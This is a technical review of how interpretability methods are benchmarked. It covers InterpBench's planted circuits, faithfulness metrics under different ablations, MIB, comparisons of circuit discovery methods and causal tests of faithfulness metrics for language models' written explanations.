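The current version of InterpBench, revised in 2025, has 86 models. Of these, 85 are based on compiled programs that do tasks such as counting tokens, removing duplicates or detecting spam keywords. The other contains a simplified version of a published circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a mango to" with "Mary". Gupta and colleagues' main evaluation covers 16 of the program-based models, which they trained until every activation swap in the validation data gave the right output.

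### How well the circuit is known

In the 16 main models, swapping a single component outside the circuit usually changed no outputs and never changed more than 9% of them. In networks trained without the strictness loss, these swaps changed far more outputs. Zero ablation gave less reassuring results. In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of the outputs.

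This can happen even if the components outside the circuit compute nothing. The strictness loss tests them only by swapping in their outputs from other inputs, so a component with a constant output passes. Later layers may still depend on that constant, which zero ablation removes.

When Gupta and colleagues replaced every component outside the circuit with its average, accuracy fell below 90% on 9 of the 16 models, and to zero on the program that counts "x". Constants can't explain this drop, because a component that never varies is equal to its average, so replacing it should have no effect. The drop is partly due to a strict tolerance, which counts an answer as wrong if it is off by 0.05 or more. With a tolerance of 0.25, accuracy on the counting task was 84%, but an error of that size is large when the answer is a fraction between 0 and 1.

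Gupta and colleagues reply that ablating many components at once can push any network into states it never normally reaches. That is reasonable, but at least some of the components outside the circuit must vary. The models trained with many simultaneous swaps may be cleaner. For the main 16 models, the circuit is known mainly in the sense that swapping any one component outside it has little effect, so a metric based on another kind of ablation could give the true circuit a lower score without being faulty.

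### Measuring realism

To check realism, Gupta and colleagues trained ordinary networks of the same size on the same tasks and compared them with three kinds of constructed model:

| | Distance between weight distributions | Correlation under circuit discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Strict training | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Training without the strictness loss | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The distance is the KL divergence between histograms of the weights for the counting task, and 0 means the histograms are identical. The correlation measures whether accuracy varied across thresholds of ACDC, a circuit discovery method, as it did in the ordinary network. At each threshold, everything ACDC rejected was ablated. These figures are averages over five tasks.

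The histogram is a weak test because shuffling all of a network's weights would leave it unchanged but destroy the computation. The correlation is more relevant because it concerns how a network responds to an interpretability method, though it covers only one method. On both measures, dropping the strictness loss brings the network slightly closer to an ordinary one. That would make sense if controlling the mechanism makes a network somewhat less realistic, but Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to support any strong claim.

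The ordinary networks in this comparison are also tiny and do only one task. The figures therefore show that strict training produces a plausible small network, but such a network may still be very unlike a language model.

### Scoring circuit discovery against the true edges

Because the true connections, or edges, are known, Gupta and colleagues can score discovery methods by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one. If two true edges score 0.9 and 0.4 and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true edge scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5.

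The evaluation covered five methods on the 16 models. ACDC removes edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal matters. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effects of all edges at once, and a variant, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients to improve the estimate. Subnetwork probing learns which components it can switch off, and a second version does the same for edges.

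A randomly chosen AUROC from ACDC's results had a 91% chance of being higher than one from EAP's, and a 74% chance of being higher than one from subnetwork probing's. Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand, had not shown whether ACDC or subnetwork probing was better.

The ranking of the top methods is less certain. Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is substantially better than the edge version of subnetwork probing (p = 0.028) but indistinguishable from EAP-IG (p = 0.099). Yet ACDC had a 54% chance of outperforming subnetwork probing and a 56% chance of outperforming EAP-IG. With only 16 models, these results don't support treating subnetwork probing and EAP-IG differently.

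Part of ACDC's lead may also come from how the benchmark was built. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the strictly trained models, possibly because training continued until every swap succeeded. They suggest that these small gradients could explain why EAP and subnetwork probing did poorly.

A method that learns from planted circuits could be even more sensitive to such quirks. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network to recognise circuit edges from a transformer's wiring diagram. To get more examples, they applied strict training to 30 further programs and kept the 8 that passed a reconstruction check. The graph network's median AUROC was 0.946 on 16 models held out from training. That is impressive, but strict training may leave a recognisable signature on components outside the circuit, which the network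 could have learned. Tan and colleagues restrict their conclusions to planted circuits.

### Tests that found circuits fail

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used compiled models to check a set of criteria for circuits. They turned three ideals into statistical tests:

- *Equivalence* tests whether the circuit preserves the model's behaviour. On a random input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better. With the tolerance they used, the circuit has to win on 40–60% of inputs.
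- *Independence* tests whether the behaviour is located in the circuit. After the circuit is knocked out, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
- *Minimality* tests whether every edge is needed. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and remove one of its edges, which gives a baseline for the effect of an unnecessary edge. Each real edge should matter more than at least 90% of these. One clear failure means that the circuit isn't minimal.

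They applied the tests to two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained transformers:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: fraction of "x" | pass | pass | pass |
| Compiled: reverse a sequence | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing repeated sequences | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object identification | fail | fail | fail |
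| Predicting a later year | fail | fail | fail |

The last two circuits are from GPT-2 small, and the other two found circuits are from toy transformers.

One reading is that the criteria are sound and the found circuits are flawed. The minimality results support this. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges from the later-year circuit, and about a fifth from the IOI circuit, with little effect on faithfulness, so those edges look unnecessary. But the circuits aren't arbitrary, since both were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

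The other reading is that the criteria suit only artificial circuits. A compiled model performs one task and uses nothing outside its circuit, so removing the rest changes nothing and the circuit would very likely pass. A language model may spread a behaviour over many components that each contribute a little, in which case no small circuit could pass.

In GPT-2 small, Gupta and colleagues found that swapping a component of the published IOI circuit changed 2.8% of outputs on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it. Some outside components mattered more than some inside. These averages exclude one feed-forward layer that the original analysis didn't study, and swapping that layer changed nearly every output. In InterpBench's planted IOI model, by contrast, swapping any component of the circuit changed at least 48% of outputs.

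The equivalence test also doesn't measure how much better or worse the circuit is than the model, only how often it is better. A circuit that was slightly worse on every input would therefore fail, while one that was much better on half the inputs and much worse on the other half would pass.

Neither reading fits all three tests. The removable edges are a real defect in two circuits, while failing the equivalence test is weaker evidence that a circuit is wrong. Passing results also need careful interpretation. In the equivalence and independence tests, a circuit passes unless the data show a clear violation, so a test with little statistical power would pass almost any circuit. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often their tests miss a violation.

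Strictly trained models would help decide between the readings, since they have planted circuits but few idle components. Shi and colleagues didn't test any. Models lost accuracy when Gupta and colleagues averaged out everything outside the circuit, which suggests that some planted circuits would fail the equivalence test too, at least with that kind of ablation.

### Planted and real circuits in one benchmark

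*MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), puts one planted circuit beside four real language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. The planted model performs IOI and gets an AUROC over its edges. The real models have no known edges, so *MIB* scores their circuits by faithfulness:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the gap between the network's scores for two candidate answers, and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. If the gap is 0 with everything ablated, 4 in the full model and 3 in the circuit, then f = 0.75. A discovery method proposes circuits of many sizes. Its overall score is the average distance of f from 1 across these circuits, so lower is better.

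Mueller and colleagues included the planted model because faithfulness doesn't show whether a circuit is complete, and nobody can practically check for omitted components, such as backups, without knowing the full set. A selection of their results on IOI shows how the two kinds of score compare:

| Method | Planted model: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2: distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5: distance (lower is better) |
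|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations version | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| EAP, swapped activations | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG, inputs version | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact patching did worse than random scores on the planted model, even though it measures the effect of every edge directly instead of estimating it and was the best method on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests edges one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing several.

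*MIB* also tests methods for locating a variable inside a model, but not on models built to contain a known one. One task is to find where a model stores whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. On Gemma-2, every method scored at about chance. Either the methods missed the variable or Gemma-2 adds in some other way, and the benchmark can't show which. A model with a planted carry variable would at least show whether the methods can find one.

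### Does success on planted circuits transfer?

The main objection to all these benchmarks is that a method or metric may work on planted circuits but fail on naturally trained models. Gupta and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to larger models, but they describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny model with one task won't give faithful results on a leading language model.

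This is plausible for methods that fail because a problem is too hard, but it doesn't hold for those that fail because of how the model was built, such as when strict training left very small gradients. Exact patching may be a counterexample, since it failed on the planted model and came first on GPT-2. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a good faithfulness score on GPT-2 doesn't prove that the circuit is correct.

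A common reply to the objection is that researchers can measure and improve the models' realism. Gupta and colleagues suggest planting many circuits in each model and controlling parts of components rather than whole attention heads. Both changes would make the models more like language models, in which many behaviours share the same components.

Some evidence also suggests that the planted programs resemble what training produces. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) reverse Tracr's process by rewriting a trained transformer as a RASP program. They then use causal interventions to find a small part of the program that is sufficient for the task. This method often recovered a simple program from small transformers that had learned to handle inputs of new lengths. The result supports using RASP programs as models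 of algorithmic tasks, but it doesn't extend to ordinary language.

Planted models are realistic in the way most useful for validation if scores on them predict scores on real models. *MIB* allows a rough check, since ten methods have IOI results on the planted model, GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5. The rank correlation between AUROC on the planted model and faithfulness on the real one is about 0.6 for Qwen-2.5 but about −0.1 for GPT-2. Leaving out exact patching raises the GPT-2 figure only to about 0.3. The faithfulness score probably causes some of the disagreement, because it is measured by swapping activations to ablate components, which favours methods that do the same. These figures are very uncertain because they rely on a single planted model, and they give no strong reason to choose a method for GPT-2 by its AUROC on a planted circuit.

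## Testing circuit faithfulness scores against reference circuits

Ordinary language models contain no planted circuit, so researchers usually use a faithfulness score to choose between candidate circuits. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how closely the output matches the full model's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Chuqin Geng and colleagues tested whether the better circuit gets the higher score. They edited circuits from earlier research to make rivals of equal size, and found that a rival sometimes scores higher despite reproducing the model's behaviour less well. How often this happens depends heavily on the type of ablation.

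### How the ablation changes the score

Researchers already knew that faithfulness scores are sensitive to how they are measured. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices behind every score, such as whether to ablate whole components or single connections, and whether to do so at every word or only some. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made all the same choices.

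The most important choice here is what replaces an activation. Zero ablation sets it to zero, which deletes everything the component contributes. Mean ablation uses an average over many prompts, and *resampling* uses the value from another prompt, called the donor. Both of these delete only what differs between prompts.

Miller and colleagues tested the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers had reported that it preserves 87% of the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong name. Other reasonable ways of measuring this gave results above 100% or below 0%. Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose the gaps on two prompts are 4 and 0.5 in the full model, and 3 and 1 in the circuit. Averaging the gaps and then dividing gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 138%.

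The choice of ablation method can also change which circuit counts as correct. In the compiled transformer that computes the fraction of "x", one connection carries token position information to the attention head, and this information is the same in every prompt. The connection seems essential under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but unnecessary under resampling, which replaces it with an identical copy.

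An earlier study tested three discovery methods based on resampling against a ground truth that included the connection, and none fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues switched to the circuit that resampling requires and adapted all three methods to work on single connections. All three then recovered that circuit perfectly.

They conclude that researchers must specify both the prompts and the ablation to define a correct circuit. On IOI, zero ablation tests whether the circuit includes the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation preserves that mechanism's effect and tests only which name the circuit selects.

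### Scoring circuits and checking them on new prompts

Geng and colleagues compare the probabilities that the full model and the ablated one give to each possible answer w. Their main faithfulness score is

F = −average of Σ p(w) ln(p(w) / c(w))

where p is the full model's probability, c is the circuit's, and the average is over 100 validation prompts. The sum is the KL divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities match, so a higher F is better. If the model gives "Mary" 0.9 and "John" 0.1, a circuit that gives them 0.6 and 0.4 has an F of −0.23 on that prompt. One that gives them 0.45 and 0.55 has an F of −0.45.

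They judge F against a separate measure of circuit quality, *held-out agreement* (Q). Q is the share of answers on 100 other prompts where the circuit agrees with the full model, including the model's mistakes. They measure Q with resampling, whichever ablation F uses. F *misranks* a pair of circuits if F is higher for the circuit with the lower Q.

Four of their tasks come from published studies of language models: IOI, *Greater-Than* (completing a range of years with a later year), *Docstring* (completing Python documentation) and *Acronym* (predicting the letters of an acronym). For Greater-Than, Q measures how often the circuit predicts a later year, rather than how often it agrees with the model. The other ten tasks come from InterpBench, whose small transformers are trained to follow a planted circuit.

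To make a candidate, Geng and colleagues remove some of the reference circuit's connections and add the same number from outside it. For Acronym, they exchange whole attention heads instead. The edits range from a single connection to 75% of the circuit, with about 30 random versions for each edit size. The IOI circuit has 963 connections, so a 20% edit replaces 193 of them. Keeping the circuit's size fixed matters because a larger circuit retains more of the model and would tend to perform better for that reason alone.

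Larger edits generally lower Q more. On IOI, average Q falls from 99% for the reference to 95% after a 5% edit, 66% after a 20% edit and 48% after a 75% edit. Geng and colleagues use Q alone to decide which circuit in a pair is better, so they don't assume that the reference is always better than an edited version.

### How often the score picks the worse circuit

These are the shares of candidate pairs that F misranked on the four language-model tasks, with the average loss of Q in percentage points in brackets:

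| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On the InterpBench tasks, the rates ranged from 0.7% to 16.3% with resampling and from 8.4% to 70.2% with zero ablation. For Greater-Than with zero ablation, F did slightly worse than chance.

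With resampling, F seldom misranks these candidates, and when it does, they usually differ little in Q. Half of the misranked pairs on the language-model tasks differ by at most one percentage point. Each of the 100 test prompts has three donors, so on a task with one answer per prompt, one point is three answers out of 300. Only 333 of the 50,535 pairs (0.7%) are both misranked and at least five points apart. The share on InterpBench is also 0.7%.

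Some of the small reversals may be due to chance, since F and Q use different prompts, but chance can't explain an average loss of 25 points. Measuring Q on both sets of prompts and counting how often the two rankings disagree would show how much misranking to expect from sampling alone.

The formula for the score also matters. On IOI with zero ablation, F misranked 19.5% of pairs, while a score based on the gap between the right and the wrong name misranked 78.7%. Across all 14 tasks with zero ablation, however, the gap score did better than F. Using several scores together doesn't solve the problem, because F, the gap score and a similar score based on probabilities often all ranked the worse circuit higher.

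### Circuits from discovery methods

Random edits produce many circuits that no researcher would propose, so Geng and colleagues also tested circuits from four discovery methods. They ran each method 30 times per task and extracted a circuit the same size as the reference. On the language-model tasks with resampling, F misranked 13.2% of the pairs from the edge version of subnetwork probing, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. The average loss was between 0.9 and 2.0 points.

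Misranking is probably more common here because both circuits in a pair come from the same method, and some methods produce circuits of nearly the same quality every time. EAP-IG's circuits for Greater-Than, for example, had an average Q of 99.7%. Choosing between methods may be easier, but the experiment didn't pair circuits from different methods. On one InterpBench task, EAP's circuits averaged 26% and EAP-IG's averaged 100%.

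Low misranking rates can also mislead. On InterpBench, the rate for EAP-IG was only 2.5%, but on seven of the ten tasks its circuits had an average Q of 100.00%. Nearly all pairs of circuits on those seven tasks must have tied on Q, and a tie can't count as misranked. Diagnosticity avoids this problem because it includes only pairs in which one explanation is better.

### Context distortion

Ablating the parts of the model outside the circuit also affects the components inside it, which still compute but now receive some artificial inputs. Geng and colleagues call this *context distortion*.

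Suppose a component in the circuit outputs max(0, x + b − 5), where x carries the answer and b comes from a component outside the circuit that always outputs 5. In the full model, the result is x. Zero ablation sets b to 0, so the result is 0 for any x up to 5, and the answer is lost. A rival circuit that includes the source of b but lacks some of the connections that supply x could then get a higher F. Resampling would leave b at 5 because b is constant. If b varied between prompts, a donor could supply a value that doesn't fit the current prompt.

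To test this explanation, Geng and colleagues chose 100 misranked pairs from their tests of discovery methods. In 53 pairs, both circuits came from a discovery method, and in the other 47, one was the reference circuit. For each pair, they restored the full model's signals on some of the ablated connections, without changing either circuit, and checked whether F now ranked the circuit with the higher Q first. They grouped the connections by the component that receives them, then tried ten sets of groups at each of five sizes, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. For 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a set that corrected the ranking on both the validation and the test prompts.

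This result is easy to overstate because the search had up to 50 attempts per pair, and the circuits in a pair differed by only 3.4 points of Q on average. With most of the signals restored, both circuits behave much like the full model, so a small change could reverse their order. To interpret the 96, we would want to know how often the same search turns a correct ranking into a wrong one.

The smallest restorations are more persuasive. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups, typically the inputs to a single component, and leave the rest of the ablation in place. Geng and colleagues don't propose restoration as a better score, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit should have computed itself.

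### What the study used as truth

Q measures behaviour, and a circuit can give the model's answers without using the model's mechanism, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. Their study therefore shows that faithfulness scores can disagree with held-out behaviour, but it is less direct evidence of whether the scores track mechanism.

Measuring Q also requires ablation. The circuit receives donor activations during that test, so context distortion can affect the measure that is meant to detect it. Using resampling for Q also favours the version of F that uses resampling. If zero ablation tests a circuit for a different task, as Miller and colleagues argue, then the 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that zero-ablation scores poorly predict behaviour under resampling, but not which ablation method gives the better account of the model.

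Q is also coarser than F. Suppose two circuits choose between "Mary" and "John" on two prompts:

| | "Mary", prompt 1 | "Mary", prompt 2 | F | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.51 | 0.99 | | |
| Circuit A | 0.49 | 0.99 | −0.0004 | 50% |
| Circuit B | 0.51 | 0.60 | −0.23 | 100% |

F ranks circuit A above circuit B, and Q ranks them the other way, so this pair counts as misranked. But A's probabilities almost exactly match the model's, and many researchers would call A more faithful.

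Because InterpBench's true connections are known, the study could have tested F more directly against the mechanism by counting how many of those connections each candidate circuit keeps and checking whether F rises with the count. Its closest result compares the planted circuit with edited versions of it. With resampling, F misranked 50 of these 1,769 pairs, and none of the errors led to a loss of five points or more. With zero ablation, it misranked 539, and 364 of those errors led to a loss of at least five points.

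The poor result for zero ablation may partly reflect InterpBench's training, which lets the planted circuit depend on constants from outside it.

### Published circuits as a reference

In real language models, circuits that researchers have worked out by hand are the obvious substitute for planted ones, but they vary in quality. In tests by Geng and colleagues, the IOI circuit agreed with the model on 99% of answers and the Docstring circuit on only 34%. ACDC and subnetwork probing found Docstring circuits of the same size that did slightly better on average. A discovery method that reproduced the published Docstring circuit exactly would score perfectly on overlap but explain little of the model's behaviour.

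Overlap with a published circuit can also be inconsistent with faithfulness. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran six discovery methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. They compared each method's 15 top-ranked components with 15 attention heads from the published circuit, using the Jaccard index (the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either). Nine shared heads give 9/21, or 0.43.

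EAP and two of its variants had perfect faithfulness scores when the researchers patched the rest of the model with activations from altered prompts, but their overlap with the published set of components was only 0.43 to 0.50. CD-T scored 0.89 on the same test and 1.00 with zero ablation, but none of its top 15 components were in the published set.

These figures don't show that CD-T found a different circuit. The overlap covers only the circuit's top 15 components, while the faithfulness scores apply to the whole circuit. In another of Seth and colleagues' experiments, the same sparsity setting kept 70% of the components. In GPT-2 small, that would be about 109 of the 156 heads and feed-forward layers. A circuit that large could contain many of the published heads below its top 15, and its high faithfulness would be unsurprising. The comparison also used only one random seed.

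Even when a circuit contains the right components, researchers' descriptions of what those components do can be wrong. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared an AI agent's explanations with those in six published analyses in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. One of these analyses had labelled a head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. The team then checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label might fit the original IOI prompts better than ordinary text, but a benchmark that treated it as correct could penalise a more accurate description.

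Agents pose another problem because their training data may include the published answers. Haklay and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.1, the model their agent used, had memorised at least one of the six analyses. It could also guess some components' roles from superficial clues. An agent's agreement with a published circuit is therefore weak evidence that it worked anything out from its experiments. Haklay and colleagues propose instead to test whether components with similar descriptions are functionally interchangeable, which requires no published answer.

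### Many circuits for one task

Even an accurate published circuit may be one of several that work equally well, as in the small XOR networks. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found similar variety in five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy the word that had followed a sequence when it appeared earlier. They ran ACDC on three samples from each of several word-frequency groups, ranging from common to rare, and obtained 75 circuits.

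In the largest model, only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits for the same group of words. Yet in every model, the circuits did about as well on the other samples' test data as on their own, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02. If a benchmark used one of these circuits as its reference, the others would score poorly on overlap even though they work about as well.

Equal accuracy doesn't prove that two circuits share a mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or give a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of these networks. In those six, the analysis they used on Pythia found differences in both structure and function. Its failure to find functional differences between common and rare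 words in Pythia is therefore more informative, though the control networks were much simpler.

They also show that a lenient test can hide missing connections. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a component if the circuit includes any of them. In the largest model, this raised accuracy for the connections shared by all the word groups from about 12% to about 97%. Geng and colleagues also kept every outgoing connection when they converted the InterpBench circuits, to match how InterpBench runs them, and in one case this turned 30 listed connections into 587. Many of their edits must therefore have replaced connections that the planted circuit doesn't list, so the size of an edit is a poor measure of damage to the mechanism.

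Circuits can also differ because of poor estimates, rather than because several are equally good. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of each connection on IOI in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was typically about half its mean. With EAP's faster estimates, it often exceeded the mean.

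They then repeated circuit discovery on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, for three tasks and three models. The resulting circuits had an average pairwise Jaccard index of 0.561 and disagreed with the model on an average of 44% of prompts. Many of these circuits therefore both differed from each other and were inaccurate, unlike the Pythia circuits.

Changing the settings had even larger effects. For IOI in a small Llama model, one circuit had a Jaccard index of only 0.071 with the most typical circuit, meaning they shared one connection out of 14. This is weak evidence of rival explanations, because both circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts. A pair of circuits for Greater-Than is stronger evidence, because they had an index of 0.086, or three shared connections out of 35, and lower error rates of 20% and 19%.

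Jaccard values from different studies aren't directly comparable, because larger circuits overlap more by chance. Two random circuits that each keep 70% of a model's components would have a Jaccard index of about 0.54. Seth and colleagues report values of 0.80 to 0.92 for repeated runs of EAP-IG, compared with the 0.561 that Méloux and colleagues found, but part of this apparent difference in stability could be due to chance overlap. Seth and colleagues kept about 70% of the components, while the Llama circuits with different settings had between 3 and 33 connections, so almost none of the overlap between the Llama circuits would be due to chance.

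A reference based on many runs would be safer than a single circuit. In the Pythia models above 70 million parameters, connections that appeared for at least three of the five word groups recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. A benchmark could require a new circuit to contain these shared connections without specifying the others, provided that the reference runs and the new circuit use the same kind of ablation.

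## Language models edited so the reason for an answer is known

Researchers compute circuits and feature attributions to explain models, but language models can also explain their own answers in words. A model may write the explanation after its answer (a *post-hoc* explanation) or reason in writing before it answers (a *chain of thought*). Either kind can be convincing without describing how the model reached the answer, so researchers have also developed faithfulness metrics for written explanations.

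To test such a metric, an experimenter again needs a better and a worse explanation of the same answer. Chan and colleagues could use random numbers as the worse attribution, but a metric could give random words a low score simply because they are nonsense. The explanations that mislead people read well and support the answer, but give a reason that the model didn't use.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava produce explanations like this by editing facts in a language model.

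### Two copies with different reasons

Suppose the question is "Is Paris the capital of France?" The experimenter edits one copy of a model so that it treats Berlin as the capital, and another so that it treats London as the capital. Both copies should answer "No", but for different reasons:

| Explanation | Berlin copy | London copy |
|---|---|---|
| "No, because Berlin is the capital of France." | faithful | unfaithful |
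| "No, because London is the capital of France." | unfaithful | faithful |

The metric scores both explanations for the same copy. *Causal diagnosticity* is the share of pairs in which the faithful explanation gets the higher score. Both explanations are grammatical and support the same answer, so a metric can't distinguish them by grammar or by the answer they support.

Zaman and Srivastava built four tasks this way:

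- *Fact-checking* asks, for example, whether Rihanna is a singer. One copy has the fact that she is a researcher, and the other that she is a lawyer.
- *Object counting* asks how many items in a list belong to a category. Of a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit, two are fruits. If an edit turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture, the answer is still two.
- *Multi-hop reasoning* requires several facts. One question is whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, who had three children. The edits give Genghis Khan seven or eleven children, so the answer stays "yes".
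- *Analogy* asks the model to complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" with a country. One copy has Paris as the capital of France, while the other has Lyon. Paris is a French city in both, so both can answer "France".

Zaman and Srivastava used two editing methods. *In-context editing* puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so the two "copies" are one network with two prompts. *MEMIT* changes weights in the feed-forward layers that store facts. MEMIT works only with simple statements about a subject and an object, so the main experiments used in-context editing. Zaman and Srivastava also supplied the explanations themselves instead of using the model's, which might not mention the edited fact.

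### Seven metrics

*Counterfactual edits* changes the question and checks how the model's explanation changes. *Simulatability* gives the explanation to a smaller language model and checks whether it helps that model predict the answer. *CC-SHAP* uses SHAP to measure how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions.

The other four metrics corrupt a chain of thought and check whether the answer changes:

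- *Early answering* cuts the explanation short.
- *Adding mistakes* replaces a word with its opposite.
- *Filler tokens* replaces every character with three dots.
- *Paraphrasing* rewords the explanation.

If one of the first three corruptions changes the answer, that suggests the model was using the explanation. Paraphrasing should preserve the meaning, so a changed answer after paraphrasing counts against the explanation.

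These four metrics were originally binary: the answer either changes or it doesn't. Zaman and Srivastava also made continuous versions. If p is the model's probability for its original answer, the score is

p(before corruption) − p(after corruption)

For paraphrasing, it is 1 minus this difference. They tested all the metrics on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, two fairly small language models.

### How the scoring changed the winner

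The first version of the study, from February 2025, found no metric that beat the random baseline of 0.5 across all tasks and models. Paraphrasing did best, with a significant advantage in five of the eight combinations. In the version published that November, filler tokens beat 0.5 significantly in all eight, and paraphrasing was among the weakest chain-of-thought metrics. These are the published scores, with Qwen before the slash and Gemma after it:

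| Task | Filler tokens | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Paraphrasing | CC-SHAP, chain of thought | CC-SHAP, post-hoc | Simulatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.501 / 0.507 |
| Analogy | 0.561 / 0.810 | 0.534 / 0.859 | 0.590 / 0.639 | 0.535 / 0.430 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.501 / 0.501 |
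| Object counting | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.499 / 0.500 |
| Multi-hop | 0.682 / 0.585 | 0.468 / 0.435 | 0.542 / 0.402 | 0.448 / 0.525 | 0.442 / 0.488 | 0.438 / 0.658 | 0.502 / 0.512 |

The first version counted a tie as a loss, which gave the binary form of filler tokens a score of 0.008 on fact-checking with Qwen. That score makes it look as if the metric almost always ranks the wrong explanation higher. The published version counts a tie as half a win, and the score is 0.500.

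If the two figures come from the same results, the metric was right on 0.8% of pairs, tied on 98.4% and wrong on the other 0.8%, so it was uninformative rather than inverted. Ties are unsurprising because the edited fact stays in the prompt, so the model can answer "No" when given either explanation or a row of dots.

Continuous scores break most of these ties. On fact-checking, the score for the filler tokens metric rose to 0.824 in the first version of the paper and 0.828 in the published one. Most of the other corruption metrics also improved, although paraphrasing fell from 0.531 to 0.425 on object counting.

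The other change was to keep the sign of the score. The earlier scoring used the absolute size of the change in probability, so a corruption that made the model *more* confident also counted as evidence of faithfulness. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.80 with the faithful explanation, 0.70 with the unfaithful one, and 0.90 when dots replace either. The unfaithful explanation scores higher on absolute change (0.20 against 0.10), but the faithful one scores higher when the sign is kept (−0.10 against −0.20).

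The effect is large in a separate test of model size. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model under the two scoring rules:

| Metric and scoring | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens, absolute | 0.299 | 0.229 | 0.330 | 0.520 |
| Filler tokens, signed | 0.578 | 0.934 | 0.663 | 0.640 |
| Paraphrasing, absolute | 0.509 | 0.711 | 0.741 | 0.525 |
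| Paraphrasing, signed | 0.488 | 0.304 | 0.386 | 0.440 |

Zaman and Srivastava have a good reason to prefer the signed version, because a model that becomes more confident without its explanation probably wasn't depending on it. But anyone who cites "filler tokens" or "paraphrasing" as the better metric has to say which formula they mean.

### Metrics that the pairs cannot test

Two of the low scores reflect the design of the test more than the quality of the metric. Counterfactual edits scored almost exactly zero in the first version because this metric needs the model to write a new explanation after each change to the question, so the prepared pair of explanations has no effect on the score. The published version leaves the metric out for that reason.

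Simulatability has a similar problem. An explanation that names Berlin and one that names London both lead the smaller model to predict "No", so the metric can barely distinguish them. Its scores near 0.5 don't show that it would fail in other settings.

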